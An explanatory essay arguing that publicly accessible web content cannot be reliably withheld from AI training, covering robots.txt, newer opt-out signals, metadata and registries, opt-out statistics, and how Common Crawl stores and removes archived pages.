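# Why Publicly Accessible Data Cannot Be Reliably Withheld from AI Use

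## The argument and the terms it uses

AI developers train their models on very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. In 2023 OpenAI and Google published instructions for site owners who want to refuse this use, which the digital-rights group EFF welcomed as a useful signal, and other developers followed. Site owners usually state their refusal in robots.txt, a small text file that a site keeps for visiting programs. One objection to relying on these refusals is that someone else has often copied the page already and can pass the copy on, so the content may still end up in an AI system even if the site owner refuses every AI company.

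Even if the publisher of a 2021 news article now refuses every AI company's crawlers, and all of them comply, copies may remain elsewhere. There may be one in the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and gives the results away, or in a training dataset that others have filtered from that archive. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public record of old web pages, may also have a copy; it holds more than one trillion pages, according to EFF (2026). Some or all of the text may also be in a search engine's index, the database of a company that sells scraped pages, or another website that quoted the article or reposted it whole. Developers may also have trained models on the article before the publisher refused.

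PPC Land reports that the New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, pointed to at least 16 million unique records from its sites in Common Crawl. The Times had asked for their removal in July 2023, but in 2025 its spokesman could say only that Common Crawl had deleted the majority. At the end of 2025 the Times also disallowed one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes its explanation that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content — including by AI companies". Publishers would have little reason to pursue archives if refusing the AI companies were enough. Their worry doesn't prove that any developer took the archived copies, but it shows that they think archives leave a gap in their control.

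### Crawlers and robots.txt

A crawler is a program that fetches a web page, saves it, follows the links on it and repeats the process. Scraping is a looser term for automatically extracting chosen content, such as prices or article text, and a scraper may visit only one site. Neither program needs special access, because each requests pages much as a browser does and the server sends them.

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, devised robots.txt in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a formal version in 2022. The standard, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, divides the file into groups. Each group names one or more crawlers and then lists the paths they should or should not fetch. Here is a complete file of three lines:

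```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /
```

GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot are two of OpenAI's crawlers, and the slash stands for the whole site. The file doesn't name CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, and it has no group addressed to `*`, which would cover any crawler the file doesn't name. Under the standard, no rules apply to CCBot in that case, so it may save every page on the site. OpenAI or anyone else can then download from Common Crawl the pages that GPTBot didn't collect.

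The owner can close this gap by adding CCBot to the list, and many do. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3 per cent of the sites it crawled refuse CCBot, against about 38 per cent for GPTBot. A `*` group would cover crawlers nobody has heard of yet, but *Considerations for AI Opt-Out* (Nottingham, 2024) points out that it would also turn away search engines unless the owner lists each one that may come in.

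The rules are requests. The standard states that they "are not a form of access authorization" and advises anyone who wants to control access to a page to use something like a password.

A newer robots.txt instruction names a use instead of a crawler, with the site owner writing `__usage_ai-training` where a crawler's name would normally go. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour this shared instruction. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the specification, and Anthropic has started building support for it. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), Microsoft will apply the instruction as it crawls from 1 February 2027, and Google aims for early 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date. The specification is still a draft with no formal standing at the IETF. The instruction will save site owners a good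 deal of work keeping lists of crawlers. It is unclear whether the companies will also apply it to pages they got from somebody else, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* leaves the details of implementation for a later update.

### Training and retrieval

In training, a developer uses a program to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the collected text well. The developer does this before anyone uses the model and cannot remove an individual article from it afterwards. In retrieval, the parameters don't change. When a user asks a question, the system fetches relevant pages, live or from a stored index, and gives the model their text along with the question.

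Site owners have to refuse training and search separately. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training material and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search results, and a site can admit one and refuse the other. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, opens a page when a user's question calls for it. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits because a user initiates them. The shared instruction of October 2026 covers only training, which the draft defines as using content to modify a generative model's learned parameters. Kessler (2026) notes in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that a `*` group does not count as a refusal of training under the draft, so a site that blocks every bot today has expressed no preference about training.

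A page saved in 2021 is about as useful for training as one saved this morning, and Nottingham notes that developers gather text with little regard to its age. Retrieval, however, often needs the current version. Old archives therefore mainly supply text for training, while search indexes and live scraping services matter more for retrieval.

### Public, free to read, free to copy, licensed

People who argue about AI and the web often use "public" for four different things.

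A page is publicly accessible if the server will send it to anyone who requests it, without a login or payment. A page is free to read if the publisher intends people to read it without paying. Most publicly accessible pages are also free to read, but some newspapers' servers send the full article to every visitor and rely on code in the browser to hide it from people who haven't subscribed. Those articles are publicly accessible but not free to read. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes the journalist Alex Reisner, who explains that Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code and so receives the whole text. Publishers could have the server withhold the article instead, but one reason they don't is that sending it lets search engines read the full text.

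Whether a page is free to copy is a legal question. Copyright law generally requires permission unless an exception such as American fair use applies, while European Union law allows some copying for data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. Digital Content Next, a trade group for publishers including the Associated Press and the New York Times, argued in a 2026 letter to Common Crawl that copyright law "is not an opt-out regime" (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). A page is licensed for AI only if the rightsholder has specifically agreed to that use. The rightsholder is often not the person who edits robots.txt. Nottingham observes that Meta, for example, writes the file that covers a photograph on Facebook.

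The argument about withholding requires only that the data be publicly accessible. It would still hold if every copy were unlawful, as long as copies existed and someone passed them on.

### The five premises

1. Anyone who can read a public page can copy it.
2. An opt-out attaches to a web address, a file or a named crawler, and does not follow the copies.
3. Intermediaries such as crawl archives, search indexes, scraping services and web archives keep copies and pass them on.
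4. Some intermediary will have a reason to supply the copies, and some developer a reason to take them.
5. Neither the law nor technical blocking recalls or closes off every copy.

Therefore a site owner cannot reliably withhold publicly accessible content from AI use.

The claim that readers can copy a page is hard to dispute, since a browser has to download the page to show it. The shared training instruction slightly qualifies the claim about opt-outs, because it names a use rather than a crawler, but it still covers only paths on the site that publishes it. There is also good evidence that third parties supply developers with data. In *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) note that many AI models use third-party crawl data and call this very common.

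The claim about motives is easier to doubt. At the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe, one AI vendor said that "there are plenty of tokens available" for training even if many sites opt out (a token is a word or a piece of one). A developer in that position might not bother to hunt for refused pages. But Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quotes an interview in which Robert Hahn of the Guardian said that AI businesses want ready-made, structured databases, and that the Internet Archive's interface for programs would have been an obvious place to get one. A developer also doesn't have to hunt for refused pages, because an archive downloaded in bulk already contains them, and taking them out is extra work.

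The claims about supply and motive require only one willing supplier and one willing developer. This makes them hard to refute but limits what they can establish. A leak to one obscure developer breaks a guarantee that content will be withheld, but the content may still be absent from every model that most people use.

Versions of the argument are about as old as the opt-outs. When OpenAI introduced its GPTBot crawler in 2023, VentureBeat thought it unclear whether blocking it would keep content out of training data, because so much other scraping was going on. Dominique Hazaël-Massieux of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, made the argument more fully in a July 2024 position paper. The paper was for a workshop held that September by the Internet Architecture Board, which is concerned with the internet's long-term technical direction.

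In *Managing exposure of Web content to AI systems*, Hazaël-Massieux (2024) compares AI systems with search engines. A search engine typically keeps its crawl data private and in one place, so the operator can delete a page when a site changes its policy or someone makes a legal demand. Many AI systems instead train on crawl data that anyone can download, with "no single point of control once that data is distributed". The trained models are then distributed too. Hazaël-Massieux treats them as lossy compressions of the data and considers it essentially impossible to remove one's content from them robustly. Hazaël-Massieux also criticizes robots.txt because it identifies crawlers rather than the systems that use their data. A site owner who wants to stop one use has to block a crawler whose data also serves other uses, and new crawlers keep appearing.

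Hazaël-Massieux's paper makes most of this argument, but it doesn't discuss why anyone would supply or take refused pages. It recommends extending robots.txt as a stop-gap while a fuller framework takes shape, so it does not treat opt-outs as pointless. OpenAI, which had more reason than most to defend robots.txt, conceded in its own workshop paper that the file is "an incomplete solution", since many creators do not control the sites where their work appears and other people quote and repost it.

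### What "withhold" and "reliably" mean

The conclusion is only that public data cannot be reliably withheld. Opt-outs can still have an effect, and research presented at the 2024 workshop indicated that their growing use was reducing the data available to AI. The existence of a copy doesn't make its use lawful. Many public pages are also missing from any given model, because no crawler saved them or the developer filtered them out. OpenAI told VentureBeat in 2023, for instance, that it removes sources with paywalls.

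How hard it is to withhold data also depends on whom the owner wants to keep out. Withholding it from one developer is easiest, and works if that developer honours refusals and checks the copies it gets from others against them. OpenAI's crawler page partly addresses this by stating that disallowing GPTBot indicates "a site's content should not be used in training", which is broader than a promise not to crawl the site with GPTBot. But the page doesn't explain what happens when the same content arrives through an archive. Withholding data from all developers requires each of them to do the same, including organisations the owner has never heard of. The shared training instruction has four backers, and it is voluntary even for them.

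The owner of an article that comes out tomorrow can set every refusal in advance, and the question is then who will copy it anyway. But withholding an article from 2021 would mean recalling copies that already exist. In 2024, Nottingham proposed a partial remedy in which a site's current policy would govern any use of its pages to build a new model, no matter when the developer obtained them. Existing models would need some kind of transition period.

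"Reliably" could mean that no AI system will ever use the content. Hardly anything on a public server could meet that standard, so on this reading the argument is true but not very interesting. It could also mean that the content stays out of most major models most of the time. Opt-outs may well achieve that for some sites, and the five premises don't rule it out. The reading that matters most to a site owner lies between these two. It means that an owner who takes every available step can count on the content staying out, without depending on the goodwill of strangers. The argument is strongest on this reading, partly because the owner has no good way to check whether the content has been used. Participants in the 2024 workshop singled out the lack of any way to monitor compliance as a cause of distrust, and some doubted that stating a preference is enough when nobody can enforce or even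 audit it.

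## Why an opt-out does not follow the copies

Anyone who refuses AI use has to put the refusal where a program will look for it, which can be at the content's address, inside the file, or on a list of works that developers check before training. Participants in the 2024 workshop on AI opt-outs saw weaknesses in all three, Nottingham and Krishnan report. A refusal at an address stays behind when someone copies the content. A refusal inside the file can travel with the copy, but software often removes it. Developers could in principle use a list of works to recognise a copy anywhere, but nobody has made such a list work for the whole web.

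### Refusals at an address

Because robots.txt is a separate file, a page that a crawler saves does not include the site's rules. If another site copies an article, crawlers visiting the copying site read that site's robots.txt, not the original publisher's. The copying site would have to repeat the opt-out in its own file, and it often has no reason to.

Newer signals are more precise but have the same limit. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, introduced Content Signals in 2025. A site adds a line like this to robots.txt:

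```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The site accepts search and refuses training. A third setting, `ai-input`, covers giving the page to a model that is answering a question. The shared training instruction of October 2026 also applies by address. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* ties each preference to a path. In the example Rijo reproduces, a site refuses training everywhere except in its press kit. Neither instruction applies to a copy on someone else's server.

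Even at the original address, the opt-out may not come from the author. The IETF group drafting a common vocabulary for AI preferences cautions that a line in robots.txt implies only that the preference comes from the server.

Google also takes the narrow view that robots.txt covers crawling and not what happens to the content later. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported this position eight days before the company backed the shared instruction. On that reading, an ordinary `Disallow` line does not forbid a developer from downloading an archived page.

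### Refusals inside the file

Image files can hold metadata, such as the picture's date, caption and photographer. One metadata field, which IPTC checks in its survey of publishers, records whether the owner permits data mining. Web publishers can reserve their rights under the TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, with a file on the site, a header that the server sends with a page, or a tag in the page's code. Like robots.txt, the file identifies pages by their address. An archive that saves a page's code also saves the tag, but extracting the plain text, which developers normally do before training, removes it.

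Embedded refusals let an author treat each work differently, and they still apply when someone moves the file to another site or stores it offline. But workshop participants pointed out that websites routinely strip metadata to make files smaller and to protect privacy, since a photo's metadata may reveal where it was taken. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (Newton-Rex, 2024) gives the example of X, which removes EXIF metadata from uploaded images. This example isn't quite conclusive, because EXIF mainly holds camera settings and location. The field that IPTC checks is in a separate block, XMP, which a service may keep even if it strips EXIF.

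Plain text has no place for an opt-out tag. On a page with many contributors, such as a comment thread, a single tag cannot easily record what each person wants.

Even if an embedded refusal survives copying, it works only if the recipient recognises it. Microsoft began treating two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI controls in 2023. According to Kessler, it will stop treating them as refusals of training after 1 March 2027, so a page saved in 2024 may keep its NoArchive tag but no longer be opted out of Microsoft's training.

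### Lists of works

A registry identifies a work by its content, so it doesn't matter where a copy is or whether it has lost its metadata. The registry's operator computes a fingerprint, a short code derived from the image, sound or text, using a method that tolerates small changes such as resizing. A developer computes fingerprints the same way for every item in a dataset and drops the items that match registered works. Rights management for photographs, music and video already often relies on registries.

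ISCC, an international standard since 2024, is one such code. Anyone who has the file can compute it without requesting a number from a central office. In *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*, Common Crawl engineer Thom Vaughan describes a pilot, partly funded by the European Union, that used ISCC to register almost 6.5 million works in 18 months, against a target of five million. Each entry includes a signed and dated statement of the work's rights status.

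CommonsDB lists works that are free to use, so it hasn't tested refusals. A registry of refusals would need a way to handle people who register works they don't own, because a signature shows who made a claim but not whether the claim is true. It would also have to be far larger. Workshop participants thought registries may work in fairly closed businesses such as commercial music publishing, but said applying them to the internet had proved problematic.

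Fingerprints also miss some copies. Newton-Rex lists modified versions, bootleg recordings of concerts, and works inside other works, such as the lyrics of a song or the dialogue of a film. A songwriter may own and register a composition, but the fingerprint of one recording won't necessarily match another band's performance of it.

### One photograph and one article

Suppose a photographer and a newspaper take every precaution against AI training. Both refuse it in robots.txt, the photo has an opt-out in its metadata, and the article's page has a TDMRep tag. Suppose also that both works are listed in a registry that every developer consults, although no such registry exists. Other people then copy each work in four ways.

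The two robots.txt files don't cover any of these copies because each copy has a new address. The table shows what probably happens to the other signals. The last column is an estimate because it depends on how much a copy can change and still match the fingerprint.

| Copy | Refusal inside the file | Match in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Photo syndicated to another newspaper | Survives if the newspaper's software keeps metadata | Likely |
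| Photo reposted on a social network | Often gone | Likely |
| Part of the photo used in an advertisement | Survives only if the designer's software keeps it | Depends on how much of the picture remains |
| Screenshot of a page showing the photo | Gone | Unlikely, unless the system searches parts of images |
| Article syndicated to another newspaper | Gone, unless the newspaper adds its own tag | Likely if the text is complete |
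| Article pasted into a forum | Gone | Likely if the text is complete |
| Three paragraphs quoted on a blog | Gone | Unlikely |
| Screenshot of the article | Gone | None, until someone turns the picture back into text |

The photographer's robots.txt still applies if a blog displays the photo directly from the photographer's server, because a crawler has to request the image from its original address.

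A screenshot defeats nearly every opt-out method, because the phone or computer creates a new image file without the original's metadata. A developer who wants the words has to convert the image to text anyway, and could check the registry then. Quotation exposes less of the text, and newspapers generally welcome it. But the quotations from a much-quoted article could together make up a large part of it.

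### The gap between crawling and use

Timing is a problem even when a copy keeps its opt-out. A crawler can read the preference when it saves the page, but a developer may train on the page years later, and the model may be used to answer questions for years after that. Often someone other than the developer runs the crawler, or the same crawl also supplies a search engine. Nottingham and Krishnan describe this gap between collection and use as perhaps the most significant problem the workshop discussed.

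Developers cannot honour some refusals precisely. An author might allow AI use except for military purposes. But a trained model draws on all its parameters for every answer, and nobody can single out the contribution of one page, so the developer can't remove that page's influence only when the model is put to military use. The developer can leave the page out of training altogether or build a separate model for each combination of preferences, but the number of models would soon become impractical.

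Authors also change their minds faster than developers replace models. Newton-Rex points out that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, came out in March 2023 and was still available in November 2024. OpenAI did not publish its opt-out instructions until 2023, so no publisher could have used them to keep an article out of GPT-4. Developers also train new models on synthetic data, meaning text that older models generated. An article may therefore influence a new model even if the developer has removed the article from the training data.

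An opt-out system also lets developers use anything that nobody has refused. Someone who wrote a blog post in 2012 had no reason to refuse training for large language models, which did not exist yet, so a developer who follows the rules can use the post. Some workshop participants were particularly concerned that this makes the system "stickier", since content from before its author had heard of these models counts as available. The author can add a refusal to the live site now, but a copy from 2012 still has none. Some authors have died or abandoned their sites, and nobody will add a refusal for them.

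The shared instruction does little about this because, under the draft, earlier robots.txt files don't count as refusals of training. A block aimed at one company also doesn't apply to others, so refusing Google-Extended, Google's existing AI control, doesn't opt a site out of training by OpenAI or Microsoft.

Applying a site's current policy to old copies, as Nottingham proposed in 2024, would help where the site still exists and the developer knows which address the copy came from. It wouldn't help with the forum post or the screenshot, because each is now at another site's address.

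### Newton-Rex's case against opt-outs

The first of Newton-Rex's ten objections is that opt-outs fail to control downstream copies. He has published his own music on MySpace, SoundCloud, Facebook, Spotify and his website, among other places, as well as sheet music through two publishers and articles in various newspapers and journals. He controls the robots.txt file only for his website, and he expects his work has turned up in places he has forgotten.

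Most of the other objections concern people who never opt out. Newton-Rex cites a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand in which 95 per cent thought AI companies must ask permission. Yet when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10 per cent did. He attributes the difference mainly to ignorance, citing teachers on the course platform Udemy, many of whom learned of an opt-out period only after it had closed. Some people may also be content to stay in if they are paid, or may not get round to opting out. The low take-up doesn't show how many people fall into each group.

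Newton-Rex objected in 2024 that opt-outs were binary, so a publisher who refused training also gave up its place in search. That part of the essay is now out of date, because OpenAI has separate crawlers for the two uses and Content Signals separate them in one line. But the separation is still incomplete. Google plans to treat the shared training refusal as a refusal of Google-Extended too, which could remove a site from Gemini answers that cite web pages. Kessler explains that the owner can avoid this with an explicit rule allowing Google-Extended, but many owners won't know they need one.

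An opt-out on an author's own site works against a developer who honours it and has no other copy, so Newton-Rex goes too far in concluding that opt-outs give rightsholders only the illusion of control. Newton-Rex also concludes that developers should have to ask first, which would put unlabelled copies off limits by default instead of leaving them available. But it would not make copies easier to trace, so a developer with an unlabelled photograph would still have to find out whose it was. A developer who ignores refusals could also ignore a requirement to ask.

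### How many sites opt out, and who decides

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, was the research on declining data presented to the workshop's participants. It examined the websites behind three AI training datasets. Restrictive robots.txt rules covered 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, but only 3.4 per cent of a random sample of sites in the datasets.

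The fullest recent count is in Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). In October 2026, Lawenda visited every domain that Common Crawl had recorded in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and 3,445,751 sites responded. Lawenda collected each site's robots.txt, its home page's headers and tags, and any TDMRep file. A classifier then compared each robots.txt with templates from platforms and hosting companies, and with the other files in the collection, to identify who had written the refusal. In a check of 300 sites against blind labels produced by a language model, the classifier was wrong about one.

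Only 45,837 sites opted out, about 1.3 per cent. The share ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. These figures exclude sites that block every crawler without naming an AI use. Including them would raise the range to between 1.19 and 4.03 per cent, so the choice makes little difference. Popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest. News publishers opt out more often still, but about half of those in IPTC's survey blocked no AI crawler.

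Many owners who opted out may not know they did. Default settings of platforms and hosting companies produced 78 per cent of Czech opt-outs, 71 per cent of Slovak ones, and between 15 and 20 per cent in the other countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak cases came from Shoptet, an online shop host whose default settings refuse AI training. Archived files from 25 sampled shops show that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet switched it on for all its shops at about the same time. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent.

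Refusals that a platform set by default covered between 60 and 95 per cent of its sites, but where owners had to switch the setting on themselves, it never covered more than 2.1 per cent. This gives some support to Newton-Rex's view that most people won't act, although Lawenda notes that some small sites may want AI systems to find them. The difference also shows that a few companies could greatly increase the number of refusals by changing a default. However, the new refusals would still be lines in robots.txt, so they would not follow copies any better than the old ones.

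Many sites that refuse AI crawlers by name don't refuse CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. In Lawenda's figures, the share of these sites that also refuse CCBot ranges from 18 per cent in Hungary to 53 per cent in Poland. Shoptet's default states a preference about training but doesn't disallow any crawler, so Common Crawl can keep saving the shops' pages.

These percentages probably make owners look more careless than they are. The list of sites came from Common Crawl, which honours robots.txt, so sites that refuse CCBot were unlikely to be on it. Lawenda also drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry, and that sample doesn't have this bias. In it, 4.30 per cent of reachable sites opted out, against 2.94 per cent on the Common Crawl list, and about half of those opting out (166 of 335) named CCBot. In IPTC's survey of publishers, more sites refused CCBot than GPTBot. So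 owners who think hard about AI crawlers often remember to refuse Common Crawl, at least for future crawls.

A developer could still recover some of the lost refusals. Lawenda dated Shoptet's change by looking up old copies of the shops' robots.txt files in Common Crawl. A developer who downloads a shop's page from the archive could look up that shop's robots.txt file in the same way and see what the shop had asked for around the time of the crawl. This takes extra work, and it helps only with copies that came directly from the original site.

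### What better signals can do

People working on new signals accept much of this criticism. One workshop participant said that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". Many thought that robots.txt should be part of a larger system, in which developers would check several places for preferences and follow a rule for combining them. The rule would cover conflicts, such as when a newspaper's site allows training but a photograph on it is marked as opted out.

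IPTC recommends thirteen techniques for opting out, but few publishers use more than one or two. Only 4 per cent of publishers that block GPTBot also have a TDMRep file. Lawenda found that TDMRep was the main signal for at most 1.73 per cent of opt-outs in any country. The IETF draft acknowledges that a recipient who doesn't recognise a method "will remain ignorant of that preference", so even a well-designed signal has no effect if developers don't look for it.

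After the workshop, the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to agree on common terms. One of its two main drafts defines uses such as AI training, and the other describes how to attach a preference to content. In the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), a site adds a `Content-Usage` line to robots.txt, with a path if the preference covers only part of the site.

Progress has been slow. A last call for objections to the drafts failed to produce agreement, and at a meeting in March 2026 the IETF group's chairs proposed removing the contentious terms and finishing a minimal version first. The group had aimed to submit both drafts as proposed standards in August 2026. But in the summer the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page listed the attachment draft as expired, and the August version of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a warning that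 it did not reflect the group's consensus.

Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that by November the group had nearly agreed on what "training" and "search" mean but was still arguing about other uses, such as giving pages to a model while it answers a question. Kelley's instruction is separate from the group's two drafts, and the group may or may not adopt it. Cooper thinks it could still become the usual way to refuse training, because the four largest search and AI companies intend to support it. The group was still working in late November, when Nottingham (2026), writing for the chairs in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, told members to stop debating competition law on its mailing list.

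A finished standard would let an owner state a preference once in a form that many developers understand. This would do more to reduce the burden of opting out, which Newton-Rex complains about, than to solve the problem he raises about copies. The workshop's priorities for the IETF were signals at an address, signals in formats that the IETF controls, a shared vocabulary and rules for combining preferences. Participants broadly agreed to leave registries, enforcement and auditing aside at first. Of the methods they discussed, only a registry could identify a copy that has lost both its address and its metadata.

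The European Commission has since taken up that idea, publishing a feasibility study in July 2026 on an EU registry of opt-outs from text and data mining. Common Crawl reports that the study concluded such a registry could complement existing methods. To identify copies, the registry would have to record fingerprints as well as web addresses, and developers would have to check all their data against it, including data from archives and other suppliers.

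## How Common Crawl is built, and why removal from it is partial

Common Crawl is probably the most important archive that developers would have to check. The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, and it publishes a new crawl nearly every month for anyone to download. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that, according to the New York Times's lawsuit, Common Crawl made up 60 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A site owner can stay out of future crawls fairly easily, but removing pages already in the archive is much harder. Some publishers accuse Common Crawl of misleading them about removal.

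### Choosing and fetching pages

CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, works from a database of web addresses. New addresses come from links on pages it has already saved and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that many sites publish for search engines. Common Crawl (2025) put the number of pages waiting to be crawled at over one trillion. A monthly crawl now covers about two billion, so crawling them all once would take about 40 years, and the engineers have to choose which pages to include in each crawl.

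A mailing-list discussion, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, describes some of the choices. Sebastian Nagel, the engineer responsible, takes only a percentage of the links in sitemaps, and only for domains that he counts as important. He ranks domains by the links between them, using Google's PageRank method and a measure called harmonic centrality. The harmonic centrality of a domain x is

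H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from another domain y to x. If three domains link to x directly and four more can reach it in two steps, x scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. A national newspaper scores far higher than a personal blog, so CCBot probably saves more of its pages.

Nagel also limits how many pages CCBot takes from one domain. In *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, another thread on the list, he discusses NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had 128,000 addresses in the December 2019 crawl, about a tenth of what Google and Bing had.

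The software also estimates how often each page changes, and it returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). A news article hardly changes after its first few days, so CCBot may save it once or twice and seldom come back. A publisher who finds no copy in the latest crawl therefore can't conclude that the archive has none.

CCBot reads a site's robots.txt before fetching its pages. Under the robots.txt standard, crawlers should not rely on a stored copy of the file for more than 24 hours, but Common Crawl promises only to check "periodically" for changes. In a 2026 letter, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes*, the News Media Alliance, a publishers' association, asked Common Crawl what "periodically" means. The answer matters to a site owner who adds a refusal mid-crawl, but it should make little difference after a month or two.

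Some crawlers falsely call themselves CCBot, according to Common Crawl's *CCBot*, so a site owner who still sees that name in the server's logs after refusing CCBot may be seeing an impostor. The owner can check the addresses in the logs against the IP addresses that Common Crawl publishes for the real CCBot.

If robots.txt allows the visit, CCBot requests the page and saves whatever the server sends. It doesn't log in, send cookies or run the page's code, so the archive doesn't contain pages that need a login or text that loads only after that code runs.

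### The files

For the November 2026 crawl, CCBot collected 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts between 6 and 19 November. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists these files (a tebibyte, or TiB, is about 1.1 trillion bytes):

| Files | Contents | Compressed size (TiB) |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | The server's full response for each page, including the page's code | 87.78 |
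| WAT | Metadata about each page, such as its links | 14.26 |
| WET | The plain text of each page | 6.03 |
| Unsuccessful responses | Errors and redirects | 2.75 |
| robots.txt | The robots.txt files that CCBot received | 0.14 |
| URL indexes | The location of each page in the WARC files, in two formats | 0.44 |

Web archives generally use the WARC format. Common Crawl divides the crawl into 100,000 WARC files, so each holds about 22,000 pages and takes up a little less than a gigabyte. The text files contain the words of the entire crawl and are small enough to fit on one large hard drive.

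Common Crawl stores the archive on Amazon's cloud and lists a web address for every file, so users can download all of it in bulk. To get a single page, a program looks it up in the URL index, which gives the name of the WARC file, the position where the page's record begins and the record's length. The program then requests only those bytes. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers, has a second copy of some recent crawls with the same index.

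Removing a page's row from the index therefore hides the page from anyone who looks it up there, but not from anyone who downloads the files in bulk.

### How much of the web it holds

Common Crawl's home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, advertises over 300 billion pages, with three to five billion new ones each month. The monthly figure looks out of date. According to announcements on Common Crawl's blog, the crawls from January to August 2026 ranged from 1.97 to 2.3 billion pages, and most of those pages weren't new. Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 830.1 million addresses that its crawler, CCBot, had never visited before. The figure for November was 767.9 million.

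The total also counts repeated visits to the same page, so the archive has far fewer than 300 billion different pages. The repeats can matter to a publisher who wants an article removed, because each one is a separate record in a separate crawl.

A crawl may include only some of a site's pages. Suganthan Mohanadasan, writing in Search Engine Journal, checked his own site and found 42 of its 97 pages in the July crawl. One of his articles appeared in only one of the previous twelve crawls. CCBot had found it through a newsletter and stored it under an address that contained the newsletter's tracking code. A publisher who asked Common Crawl to remove the article by its normal address could easily miss that copy, so asking it to remove the whole domain is safer.

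Three of Common Crawl's engineers, Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano, have tried to estimate coverage from the overlap between crawls. Their model assumes that each crawl catches a share c of existing domains, and that a share α of domains survives from one crawl to the next. The share of one crawl's domains that reappears k crawls later should then be c × α^k, which is 49 per cent after ten crawls if c is 0.6 and α is 0.98. The total number of different domains found across a series of crawls should lead to the same values of c and α, but Common Crawl reports that it didn't for the crawls from 2020 to 2025. The engineers could reconcile the two measures by assuming that some domains form a persistent core while others come and go.

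Common Crawl may therefore miss obscure parts of the web by chance. Large publishers have the most to lose, but they are probably in the core, so they can't count on being missed.

CCBot also cuts off very long files, but few news articles come near the limit. It was 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and is now 5 MiB.

### What a removal request can change

If a publisher blocks CCBot in its robots.txt in 2026, CCBot stops collecting the publisher's pages, but an article it saved in 2021 stays in the archive. Common Crawl doesn't apply the current robots.txt to pages it has already published.

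The publisher can also write to Common Crawl, which might keep the address out of future crawls, remove it from the public index or delete the record from the stored files.

| Measure | Is the 2021 copy in the stored files? | Can people find it through the current index? | Can CCBot save the article again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing CCBot in robots.txt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Filtering the address from future crawls | Yes | Yes | No |
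| Hiding the address in the index | Yes | No | Yes, unless the publisher also refuses |
| Deleting the record | No | No, once Common Crawl updates the index | Yes, unless the publisher also refuses |

None of these measures affects copies people have already downloaded. Hiding an article works only against people who use the current index. Someone who downloaded the index in 2022 still has the article's file name and position, and can go straight to it.

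### The Atlantic's investigation and Common Crawl's reply

In an investigation published by The Atlantic on 4 November 2025, the journalist Alex Reisner looked into two removal requests, one from the New York Times and one from the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rightsholders in Denmark. Common Crawl had agreed to remove the Times's articles and had confirmed the Danish request, but Reisner found that content from both was still available.

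Reisner also found no sign that Common Crawl had modified any of its content files since 2016, which suggests it had deleted nothing from them in about nine years. Yet the search tool on its website returned "no captures" for sites whose pages were still in the files. Reisner concluded that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers. He also reported that it was collecting paywalled articles and supplying them to AI companies.

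Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), calling the accusation of lying false. He writes that Common Crawl answers publishers promptly and has cooperated with the Times and the Danish group as far as was technically possible. But he says it stores its archives in WARC files, which it cannot edit after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it filters the addresses concerned from later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools. He describes this as standard practice in large web archives.

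Skrenta says Common Crawl designed the search tool for efficient search, not for confirming removals, and that a "no captures" result reflects how the index is generated and isn't deception. He adds that nobody at Common Crawl ever claimed the removals were instantaneous or complete, and he invited The Atlantic to inspect the datasets.

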